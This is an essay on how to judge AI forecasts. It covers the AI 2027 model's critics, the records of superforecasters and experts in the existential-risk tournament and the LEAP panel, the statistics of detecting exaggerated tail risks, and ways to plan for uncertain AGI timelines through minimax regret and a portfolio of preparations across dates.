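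The model also helps show which disagreements matter. Lifland and Jurkovic seem to disagree enormously about how good a superhuman coder has to be, but on the faster curve their disagreement shifts the forecast by less than eight months. Whether doublings get shorter matters far more, and researchers can test that as METR's measurements accumulate. Lifland said that even someone who was sure that doublings don't get shorter, apart from the effects of AI on research, would still get a more than 10% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from the other parts of the revised model. An official considering a cheap precaution may not need to know more than that. The student whose threshold was 20% would need to decide whether to believe the rest of the model too.

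These benefits depend on readers knowing which parts of a model came from measurements and which from guesses. A smooth probability distribution hides the difference, and the most widely shared graph hid it completely. titotal's six curves involve no simulation or probabilities, but they let a reader see what someone would have to believe to expect a superhuman coder in 2027.

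## Whether a record of accuracy can stand in for an argument

*AI 2027* states its assumptions, so other people can dispute them. Many forecasters publish much less of their reasoning. A superforecaster who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 0.4% may give a few paragraphs of reasons that wouldn't persuade a sceptic, and ask for trust because earlier forecasts were accurate. This is warrant from practice, like that of the reliabilists' birdwatcher, who is nearly always right but can't say how. If a record is enough, readers can skip the arguments about AI and look for the people who have been right most often.

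In world politics, a record of accuracy can stand in for an argument quite well. In 2011 the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers entered a four-year forecasting contest held by IARPA, an agency that funds research for American intelligence. *Asking Better Questions* (2023) recounts that they recruited volunteers online, picked out the 2% who consistently did best, and put these "superforecasters" in teams. The teams won easily, even against intelligence analysts. More recently, researchers compared forecasts on about a million resolved questions from four platforms with what happened. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that the forecasts generally matched the observed frequencies across 12 subject areas, though some highly consequential areas showed a systematic bias.

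### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is president, wanted to know whether skill on short-range questions is any guide to long-range risks. Its tournament, described in *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. They made forecasts about nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI, looking from a couple of years ahead to the end of the century.

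*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the tournament worked. Participants first forecast alone. Superforecasters and experts then discussed the questions in separate groups. Next, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the combined group argued and forecast again. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions due to resolve in 2024 and 2030. For questions about 2100, they instead rewarded persuasive explanations and accurate predictions of what the other participants would say.

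In an essay at AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this substitute works for forecasts of extinction. They argue that predicting other people's answers leads to the truth only if more effort brings everyone closer to it, which is unlikely when there is little evidence to study. Anyone who enters a similar tournament now can also start from the published medians and adjust them slightly, so the range of estimates might narrow without anyone having learned anything.

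The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that arguing changed few people's minds, even among the most active participants. At the end, the median expert still gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. Participants who commented on the announcement said the format, as well as the subject, made it hard to change minds. They had to argue in written comments with a dozen mostly anonymous people, and one recalled waiting more than a week for replies.

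Another commenter noticed that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, whose members have long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts' median may therefore not represent experts in general. The two groups may have differed more in temperament and acquaintances than in knowledge.

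### The questions resolved by mid-2025

By the summer of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both the superforecasters and the experts had underestimated AI. In July 2025 AI systems performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across this question and three others, on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts 24.6%.

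The experts gave the four outcomes between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. One fact explains all four outcomes, that language models improved faster than most people expected, so the evidence is closer to a single ratio of two to four in the experts' favour. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1, but that figure would be right only if the outcomes were independent. A single surprise at 2.3% shouldn't destroy anyone's reputation, since a well-calibrated forecaster will see an event with that probability happen about once in every 43 tries.

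Both groups made the opposite mistake on green technology. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. Narayanan and Kapoor had advised anyone who insisted on using the tournament's risk estimates to prefer the superforecasters', because earlier research found that experts in a subject forecast worse than trained generalists. These results don't support that preference, and on AI they slightly favor the experts.

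Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that always predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts did better than most individuals, but it didn't clearly beat the trend rule. On the resolved questions, the no-change rule did at least as well as a typical superforecaster, so anyone relying on records alone would have to trust it at least as much. But the rule gives human extinction a probability of zero, and nobody would trust it about that, because it would give the same answer however dangerous AI became. This objection is an argument about how the rule works, so someone who makes it is no longer relying on the record alone.

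### Underestimating AI, repeatedly

Later forecasts of AI progress mostly erred in the same direction. One of the starkest cases involves the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers predicted that AI would solve a problem of this kind in 27 years, or about 2050, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. Over 1,000 researchers answered a similar survey in December 2024, and their median forecast was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, with a computer-checked proof that its AI agents had found.

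The experts on the LEAP panel came closer. In August and September 2025, 277 of them estimated the chance that AI would solve such a problem or substantially help to solve one. Their median estimates were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). They disagreed a good deal. Across all questions, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in experts' forecasts to differences between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. Even in the summer of 2026, a few months before the solution, leading human and AI forecasters put the chance of a solution that year at only 5%.

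The table shows some other forecasts that Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the LEAP panel, and the Forecasting Research Institute have compared with results:

| Quantity | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a test of hard programming problems | 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 (median LEAP expert, late 2025) | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 (median LEAP expert, spring 2026) | 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May 2026 |
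| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 (Todd, August 2025) | 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Some of these results are weaker than they look. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* pointed out that the hard programming test had only 15 problems. When the experts answered, the best models had each solved one, and the new model solved five. The time-horizon result is harder to dismiss. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* says METR published it while the survey was still open, so the panel's forecast for December had nearly come true before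 all its members had answered.

In the October 2026 review of these forecasts, Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public had been furthest off, and that AI experts had done better but still expected too little progress. The main exception was AI company leaders, whose six-month predictions tended to come true in six to 18 months. Todd's own five formal forecasts on the panel included two bad misses, both too slow. One cause was that Todd often chose a figure halfway between the slow trend and the faster one that began in 2024, because nobody could tell in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last.

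People who already expected rapid progress did much better, at least over one year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analysed a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On RE-Bench, the machine-learning test that *AI 2027* also used, they forecast 1.1 and the result was 1.13. They overestimated progress on a coding test (88% forecast, 80.9% actual) and underestimated it on a cybersecurity test (62% forecast, 82% actual).

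Ajeya Cotra came third of the 421, about as good a record as a single year can give. On 14 January 2026 she forecast that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a range from 15 to 40. Seven weeks later, after Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, she called this forecast much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours. The rough November estimate of about 40 hours for the best systems is at the top of her January range and well below her March guess. Cotra knew that good forecasters keep underestimating AI, corrected for it, and may have corrected too much. Anyone who raises a good forecaster's figure for the same reason could make the same mistake.

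### Forecasts that came too early

The longer record includes forecasts that were too optimistic. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, forecast that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. A computer first beat the reigning world champion in a match 39 years later, in 1997. In 1965 Simon expected machines to be able to do any work a man can do within 20 years, and in 1967 Marvin Minsky expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be substantially solved within a generation. All three knew as much about AI as anyone alive, and Simon later won a Nobel prize, but their technical achievements didn't give them a record of forecasting AI, which nobody had then.

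Some prominent recent forecasts failed too. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had followed 11 of them by September and settled five. Four had missed:

- Geoffrey Hinton's advice in 2016 to stop training radiologists, because AI would outdo them within five years
- Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code by 2025
- Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
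- Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year

The one success was the forecast of a gold medal at the mathematics olympiad, the event that superforecasters had given 2.3%.

The ledger seems to contradict Todd's praise for company leaders because the two use different measures of accuracy. A forecast that comes true a year late is a miss in the ledger but a small error by Todd's measure. A year's delay may hardly matter to a student choosing a career, but it may matter more than anything else to an investor who has borrowed money. The ledger also covers only the "loudest" predictions, and people who want attention probably make bolder claims, so its 20% success rate can't be taken as the rate for AI forecasts in general.

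Sceptics have also made wrong predictions, though these attract less notice. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor marks as false a 2023 guess that AI would still fail at one kind of simple word puzzle in 2025.

### Choosing winners afterwards

With so many forecasts to choose from, people can find a forecaster to support any view. If 1,000 people answer eight yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, about four of them will get all eight right (1,000 divided by 2⁸), and anyone who hears only about those four will think they have found something remarkable. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who foresaw AI's success in mathematics, in July 2025. Before trusting his next forecast, one would want to see all his earlier ones, including those that nobody repeats.

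The danger is greater with AI because the questions are closely related. When progress is fast, it is fast on most tests at once, so people who always predict fast progress will rank highest on nearly all of them. The top-ranked forecasters of 2025 and 2026 will mostly be people who expected a lot from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute has said it looks forward to finding the LEAP panelists who were most accurate on questions like the programming test and seeing what they believe about other topics. Those beliefs are worth knowing, but they will count as evidence only if the panelists the institute picks then do better than the rest on questions that were unresolved at the time.

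More pessimistic forecasters can make the same mistake. A commenter on the institute's announcement listed forecasters who had done exceptionally well in a 2023 contest and noted that several gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter admitted that the list was tiny and that a worried reader would be more likely to notice it. Nuño Sempere, a member of Samotsvety, one of the groups on the list, raises the same problem in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*. His group expects a lot from AI, while the superforecasters in the tournament expected less, and both can point to good records. Someone looking for "the best forecasters" can therefore get either answer, depending on which group they find first.

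### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor make a more mathematical objection, that even a very long record can't show that a forecaster exaggerates rare risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they forecast. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G reports 1% for any event less likely than that, even one with a one-in-a-million chance. They say it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, and a trillion under the Brier score, before F had a 95% chance of a better average score than G. They conclude that this kind of exaggeration is "simply empirically undetectable".

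One can check this. Write ε for G's floor of 0.01. The two forecasters differ only on events whose true probability p is below ε, and those make up 1% of the total. On such an event G's expected Brier score is worse by (ε − p)². Averaged over all events, that comes to:

Brier gap = ∫₀^ε (ε − p)² dp = ε³/3 ≈ 0.00000033

The same calculation for the logarithmic score gives approximately:

Logarithmic gap ≈ ε²/4 = 0.000025

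Luck makes single scores vary far more than this. The variance of a score (the average squared distance from its mean) is 7/180, or about 0.039, under the Brier rule and 1/4 under the logarithmic rule. If F and G answer separate sets of N questions each, the difference between their average scores has a variance of twice that figure divided by N. For F to have a 95% chance of coming out ahead, the gap must be 1.645 standard deviations, so:

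N = 2 × 1.645² × variance / gap²

This gives about 1.9 trillion questions for the Brier score, as Narayanan and Kapoor said, and about 2.2 billion for the logarithmic score, some 20 times their figure. Their footnote gives a hundred million for the logarithmic score because it keeps only the power of ε, 1/ε⁴, and leaves out a constant of about 22, so including the constant makes their case stronger.

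The assumption of separate question sets makes it much too strong, however. In a tournament, everyone answers the same questions. If a surprising event spoils F's score, it spoils G's too, and the luck cancels. On 99% of the questions the two give identical answers, so there is no difference between them to blur the comparison. The variance of the difference on one question falls to about ε⁴/3 for the Brier score and ε²/4 for the logarithmic score, and the factor of 2 disappears from the formula:

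| Scoring rule | Separate questions | Same questions |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 1.9 trillion | 81,000 |
| Logarithmic | 2.2 billion | 110,000 |

Either way, it now takes about 100,000 questions. That number is rough, because only about 1,000 of the questions would concern events below 1%, and only about five of those events would happen, which is too few for the formula to be exact. The total is far less than a trillion but still far more than any person will answer. Most of the questions are wasted, because F and G agree on them.

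A better test would use only events on which the forecasters disagree. In Narayanan and Kapoor's other example, one person puts a risk at 1% and another at one in a million. Suppose the two disagree in the same way about 300 unrelated risks, and none of the 300 comes true. The person who said 1% gave that result a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, while the other thought it almost certain. The evidence would favour the lower figures by 20 to 1. If one of the events did happen, that event alone would favour the 1% figure by 10,000 to 1. So people can detect exaggerated tail risks with a few hundred well-chosen questions.

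Narayanan and Kapoor can still rely on the point they made before the arithmetic, that the 300 risks would have to resemble extinction by AI closely enough for skill at forecasting them to suggest skill at forecasting it. A forecaster might learn to judge the chance of dam failures, volcanic eruptions and bank runs extremely well and have no idea whether people can control a superintelligent machine. Their conclusion about AI therefore still stands, but it now depends on how different AI is from other risks and hardly at all on the mathematics of scoring.

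Records of rare events can mislead in the other direction too. Sempere imagines a world in which a pandemic or some other catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year. The chance that none happens in 20 years is about two in three (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). If none does, a forecaster who said 0% every year has a perfect score, and the forecaster who correctly said 2% has a slightly worse one.

### From two years to thirty

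The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within about two years. Tetlock wrote in 2015 that there was no evidence of anyone predicting political or economic events ten years ahead, apart from obvious ones and lucky hits. In his earlier research, experts' accuracy had fallen towards chance at five years. A 2023 study that he co-wrote had more encouraging results: experts who forecast slow-moving features of world politics 25 years ahead had a Brier score of 0.07, which Sempere calls not terrible. But someone who gives a probability of 8% to events that happen 8% of the time also scores about 0.07, without knowing anything about the particular cases, so a good score on slow-moving questions may only reflect how rarely change occurs.

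Sempere suspects that success at short-range forecasting teaches habits that make longer-range forecasts worse. "Things will change more slowly than you think" is good advice for a question that closes in six months, and a forecaster who follows it, perhaps unknowingly, will win contests. The no-change rule's strong performance in the tournament fits this suspicion, as does the superforecasters' poor performance on AI, the subject where things changed most.

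Superforecasters also revise their opinions, so a reader has to decide which opinion their record supports. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, LEAP's superforecasters raised their estimate of AI's importance by 2040 about twice as much as its experts did, and they now expect AGI slightly sooner than the experts do (a median of 2047 against 2050). Both dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert gives an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the experts' median would be in the late 2050s. No forecaster's record shows whether these dates are too late. The panel has repeatedly underestimated progress in its one-year forecasts, but misjudging how fast test scores rise doesn't necessarily mean misjudging when AI will outperform the best professionals at almost all desk work.

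In a small direct test, the survey of 421 people found that those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate in their forecasts for 2025 as those who expected them later. The group with later dates did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. If people with different long-range views make equally good short-range forecasts, we can't use short-range accuracy to judge whose long-range view is right. Epoch AI's explanation is that people can agree about test scores and disagree about how much the scores matter.

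### From capabilities to everything else

Forecasts about AI's effects need knowledge of voters, officials and markets. In *Forecasting alpha is running out* (1 December 2026), Nardo argued that the people with the best records on AI earned them by extending capability trends that others found too strange to believe, and that this skill will soon matter less. Nardo went through Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay claim by claim. Kokotajlo correctly predicted the size of the largest training run in 2024, and that chatbots would learn to reason by writing notes to themselves and would then become agents. He was wrong that the internet would split into separate ideological networks, and he overestimated how much AI propaganda would surge.

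Nardo thinks *AI 2027* shows the same pattern. Its predictions about technology are roughly on track, but its prediction that China would bring its AI laboratories under central control by mid-2026 failed. Progress will now depend on questions that nobody can answer by extending a straight line on a graph, such as whether the United States and China negotiate, and whom the public blames for lost jobs. Two essays and one main author are a small sample, but the survey of 421 people shows a similar pattern. Their forecasts were close on most of the technical tests, but they expected AI companies' yearly revenue rate to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. The first forecast was too low and the second too high, so a reader couldn't have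 corrected both with the same adjustment.

Forecasts of larger-scale economic effects are a partial exception. Todd says that most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large change in employment or total output by now. Again, the no-change rule would have done as well. A record of correctly predicting no change gives no information about when change will begin, so the test will come if AI starts to affect those figures.

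AI systems that make forecasts have the same limits, though they now have records of their own. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI programs by a margin that was almost certainly within the range of luck. A year earlier the professionals had won clearly. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that, on another leading test, most of the questions resolved so far were short-range ones with plenty of data. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' forecasts, but this limited objection is correct. Developers also replace their models every few months, so the program people are about to consult is rarely the one that earned the record.

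*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists kinds of question on which these systems may not do as well. One kind is the conditional question, which asks what will happen if something else does, such as whether a stock market crash becomes more likely if the Democrats win an election. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, and they did much worse than on ordinary ones.

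Causal questions are even harder. If the Democrats won because the economy was already failing, a bad economy would follow their victory even though they hadn't caused it. Nobody can rerun the election to check, so the institute is trying the systems on a computer strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

Alexander also lists AI progress itself, which both human and AI forecasters have gotten wrong year after year. However, some of the experts Alexander consulted don't agree that there is a problem to explain.

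A government considering a law on AI needs to know whether the law would make a catastrophe less likely. Almost no forecaster, human or machine, has a record on causal questions of that kind. A superforecaster's past success with elections and wars gives some reason to trust their estimate of whether a bill will pass, but very little reason to trust their view of what the bill would prevent.

### From milestones to catastrophe

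Narayanan and Kapoor trust a forecaster's good record on AI milestones as a guide to the next milestone, but not to human extinction. They write that if a forecaster with a superb record on elections predicted that aliens would land within a year, nobody should become more inclined to expect aliens.

The tournament's organisers checked this by dividing the participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and comparing their estimates of the risks by 2100. Accuracy had almost no correlation with these estimates, either for AI or for the other dangers. This doesn't prove that skill doesn't transfer, because 38 questions measure skill crudely and the groups differed little in accuracy. But it does mean that nobody can currently use the tournament's results to choose between the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%. The participants who were best at predicting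 other people's answers did give lower risks, but since most people in the tournament gave low risks, that may show only that they had a good sense of the average opinion.

Some of the figures may be too unstable for a record of accuracy to support. In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. Forecasters who are used to probabilities should be less easily swayed by the wording, as an employee of the institute replied, but nobody had tested how much less.

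In a follow-up project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply. The worried group, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. But the institute found that the most and least worried forecasters gave surprisingly similar forecasts on 45 indicators that would resolve sooner. If both sides expect the same things in the next few years, their records will be about equal whatever happens, and their estimates of catastrophe will still differ more than a hundredfold.

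The 22 participants therefore looked for the exceptions, questions due to resolve by 2030 whose answers would most change their minds about the risk. To choose one, they had to explain why a result would make catastrophe more or less likely, and the other side could dispute that reasoning before any result was known.

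## Whether one can plan well without a forecast

Most of the questions that might settle these disagreements won't resolve for years, and people have to make plans before then. If they could plan well without knowing when AGI will arrive or how dangerous it will be, they wouldn't need forecasters to agree. Some of the best-known critics of AI forecasts recommend trying to plan this way.

titotal ended the critique of *AI 2027* by advising people to look for plans that are "robust to extreme uncertainty in how AI actually goes", and to avoid actions that would backfire if they turned out to be badly wrong. In the comments, Eli Lifland mostly agreed about avoiding actions that would backfire if AGI took decades. But he thought it hard to find robust plans without at least a vague idea of how likely the various outcomes are, and he noted that titotal hadn't said how probable AGI was by 2030.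 Another commenter, Gregory Lewis, suggested that people who want models should use a wide collection of them, including some in which progress stalls, and give *AI 2027* very little weight. Such weights are probabilities, so this is still a forecast, though a much broader one.

Narayanan and Kapoor give governments similar advice. In their 2024 essay at AI as Normal Technology, they recommend policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. They add in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that a policy should remain helpful, or at least harmless, if its main assumptions prove wrong. They list many "no regret" policies that they think pass this test, such as protecting the free press, funding research on AI risks, hiring technical experts into government and building early-warning systems.

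They also favour some policies that don't pass it. They say that encouraging open releases of AI models and having several competing regulators would help if AI is a normal technology, but might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend pursuing these policies cautiously for now, while preparing to change course. That advice depends on a forecast that superintelligence is unlikely to arrive before governments can change course.

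A plan can also be robust to one kind of uncertainty but not another. Some campaigners for pausing AI development say a pause makes sense however soon advanced AI arrives. Perhaps it does, but if AI is not very dangerous, a pause would sacrifice the benefits of AI for little gain.

Both sides support the "no regret" policies. In their joint statement, Kapoor, Narayanan and three of *AI 2027*'s authors backed independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government and a ban on giving current AI systems autonomous control of critical infrastructure. But in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that they had yet to see concrete federal action even on transparency and audits. Even with audits in place, a government would have to decide whether to restrict a model that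 an auditor thought dangerous, and the two sides disagree about that decision.

### Regret instead of probability

Researchers have developed methods for planning under "deep uncertainty". Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND described this in 2003 as a situation in which decision-makers don't know, or can't agree on, how the system works, how probable the outcomes are, or how to value them. Planners write down a range of scenarios without assigning them probabilities, test each plan in every scenario, and look for one that does tolerably well in all of them. With a computer, they can test thousands of combinations of assumptions, identify the conditions in which a plan fails, and try to fix it.

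Some plans also change as events unfold. Under Britain's plan for protecting London from tidal floods until 2100, officials can bring measures forward or postpone them depending on how fast the sea rises. This works because the sea rises slowly, so officials can expect years of warning. Planners may get much less warning of changes in AI. Anthropic noticed one acceleration in its own research only after it had happened.

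One rule for choosing between plans without probabilities is minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951. A plan's regret in a scenario is how much worse it does than the best plan for that scenario. The rule is to choose the plan whose largest regret across the scenarios is smallest.

Suppose a foundation can prepare for AGI arriving early, prepare for it arriving late, or split its money equally between the two. The table shows the results, scored from 0 to 10.

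| Plan | AGI arrives early | AGI arrives late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare for early arrival | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Prepare for late arrival | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Split the effort | 7 | 7 | 3 |

Splitting scores 7 because the foundation funds the best projects first, so half the money achieves 70% of the results. Splitting is the minimax regret choice, and most forecasters would agree with it. If p is the probability of early arrival, the expected scores are 10p for the early plan, 10(1 − p) for the late plan and 7 for splitting. Splitting is therefore best whenever p is between 30% and 70%, so forecasters who put p at 35% and 65% can agree on the plan without settling their dispute.

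### When splitting is the worst plan

Now suppose that neither kind of preparation achieves much unless the foundation pays for all of it:

| Plan | AGI arrives early | AGI arrives late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare for early arrival | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Prepare for late arrival | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Split the effort | 0.5 | 0.5 | 9.5 |

Splitting now beats the early plan only if p is below 5%, and beats the late plan only if p is above 95%. At every probability in between, it has the lowest expected score of the three plans, and it never has the highest. Minimax regret still selects it, because its maximum regret is 9.5 and that of each other plan is 10. With these payoffs, the rule would select splitting as long as it achieved anything. The foundation would do better to toss a coin between the other two plans, which would give it an expected score of 5 whatever the date.

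Someone with an imprecise credence can avoid this mistake. If their whole range lies between 5% and 95%, both full plans beat splitting at every probability in that range. But to choose between the full plans, they need to know whether p is above or below 50%, and forecasters disagree on that kind of question.

Economists call it a corner solution when the best choice is to put everything into one option. Whether the best plan in this example is a corner solution depends on how much half the effort achieves. If splitting the effort scores more than 5, it is the best plan for some values of p. If it scores exactly 5, it ties for best only when p is 50%. If it scores less than 5, it is never best, and it is the worst plan over a range of probabilities that widens as its score falls.

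In a 2025 reply to titotal, someone who works on AI governance argues that the field often presents choices like this. What is politically possible in the next two to five years is very different from what is possible over several decades. People planning careers face a similar choice between seeking influence now and spending years building expertise, and anyone who tries to do some of each may be badly placed whether advanced AI arrives soon or decades from now. Because there is no safe plan to fall back on, even rough evidence about dates and payoffs is valuable.

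### How common are corner solutions?

The same reply discusses decisions in which hedging works well. After reading forecasts such as *AI 2027*, some people saved more, moved into AI safety, or put off buying a house, starting a doctorate or having children. The author considers these reasonable precautions that do no irreversible damage if AGI comes late. That is true of saving more, which requires little sacrifice and is useful in any future, but less clearly true of delaying children, since some people can't do so for long.

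Corner solutions are likely when a person can't do two things at once, when a project needs a minimum size to work, or when one policy undermines another. Narayanan and Kapoor describe such a policy conflict in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Limiting who can obtain powerful AI might help contain a superintelligence, but it would concentrate the market and leave society more exposed if the limits failed. Spreading AI widely would make society more resilient to ordinary misuse, but it might release something nobody can control. They conclude that compromise between these approaches is "unlikely to work".

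Their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute gives a reason to expect partial controls to do badly. Openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restricting a few leading companies delays the spread of dangerous abilities by months at most. To delay it longer, a government would have to restrict open models and access to capable models over the internet. Partial controls could therefore impose many of the burdens of full control without much of the protection, although defenders could make some use of the extra months.

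Large groups can avoid some problems that individuals face. One person can't spend the next decade both in a minister's office and in a research institute, but if a thousand people work on AI policy, half can take each route full-time. Whether that is the best division depends on how much each additional person contributes. The reply to titotal argues that both kinds of governance work are so neglected that neither has nearly enough people. If the five-hundredth person contributes as much as the first, splitting scores 5 in the example, which is not disastrous, but the group would still do better by concentrating on the more probable date.

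### A portfolio across dates

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues in detail for dividing the work. He thinks the evidence doesn't justify confidence in either early or late dates, because well-informed people disagree and many of them are uncertain themselves. His median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% chance that it arrives between three and 100 years from now.

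Even forecasters known for predicting early dates can have broad distributions. When Ord wrote, Daniel Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance that AI would match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks during the current American presidential term. He gave 35% to the next term, 13% to the one after that and 24% to later dates. Someone who planned only for the most likely term would ignore outcomes with a combined probability of 65%.

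Ord warns officials against choosing whichever credible date is most convenient, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He also warns them against waiting for the uncertainty to go away, because it may last until AI is already transforming the world. He wants governments and universities to do more to prepare for advanced AI arriving early, when people would be least ready.

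Ord thinks people who already work on AI safety may be neglecting projects that take five years or more. A book might need five years to have much effect, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within that time at about one in five, so a book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He also cites Giving What We Can, which he co-founded in 2009 to encourage people to donate part of their income, and which more than 10,000 people have since joined. He guesses that when someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after they allow for the chance that transformative AI arrives first.

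This reasoning still depends on a forecast. Suppose a writer could choose a quick project worth 60% as much as a successful book. At Ord's 20% chance of transformative AI within five years, the book is the better choice because its expected value is 80% of a successful book's. At 50%, the quick project would be better. The writer needs to know only whether the chance is above or below 40%, but people who work on AI disagree about that.

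A foundation that can divide its money may need even less precision. Suppose that each doubling of the money spent on preparing for a given date adds the same amount of value if AGI arrives at that date. If x is the share spent on early arrival, the expected value is, up to a constant:

p ln x + (1 − p) ln(1 − x)

This is highest when x equals p, so a foundation that thinks early arrival has a 20% chance should spend 20% of its money preparing for it. If preparing for early arrival matters twice as much, perhaps because nobody would have time to correct mistakes, the best share rises to 2p/(1 + p), or 33%. Ord recommends this kind of extra hedging.

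A portfolio of this kind also reduces the harm from forecast errors. Suppose the two dates matter equally and p should be 20%. If the foundation uses 35%, the loss is equivalent to wasting about 5% of its budget, and if it uses 55%, about 23%. In the second table, using 55% would lead the foundation to choose the early plan, with an expected score of 2 instead of 8, a loss of three-quarters. An exact forecast therefore matters less when a planner gains more by dividing the effort.

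Some readers of Ord's essay accept the broad distribution but still think most people should concentrate on early dates. They argue that fewer people are working on AI safety now than will be later, that early arrival is more dangerous, and that work done for early dates usually remains useful if AGI comes late, while work done for late dates is less often useful if AGI comes early. If they are right, the best portfolio of work could be weighted heavily toward early dates. Ord agrees that current neglect makes work on AI safety more valuable now, so the disagreement is mainly about how much more valuable, which can't be determined from the shape of the distribution.

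### Planning as the military does

In their RAND review, Sarma and colleagues recommend treating AGI forecasts as scenarios, the way defence planners treat possible wars. Officials would ask how to prepare for a range of futures instead of arguing about one date. Language models drafted most of the review, and researchers checked and revised it.

The review separates investments useful in every scenario from strategies that depend on a timeline. Technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems and international forums for coordination belong to the first group. A government that imposes strict safety requirements soon is assuming that AGI will come early, while one that waits to see what happens to jobs before helping workers is assuming that it will come late. Sarma and his co-authors want governments to state such assumptions openly and revisit them as evidence arrives.

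They also match the timing of each policy to the evidence it needs. Support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts, because stopping and starting is expensive. Governments can adjust help for workers as they observe the effects on employment, but they need to build the systems for delivering it years beforehand. Security measures should follow as soon as someone demonstrates a dangerous ability, and should be planned around the shorter of the plausible timelines, because building testing facilities too early does far less harm than being unprepared.

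This last argument is sound for measures with small downsides, which can be worth taking even when the probability is low, but the review warns against taking it too far. Early regulation might protect large companies from competitors and discourage useful research, and these harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions people never attempted.

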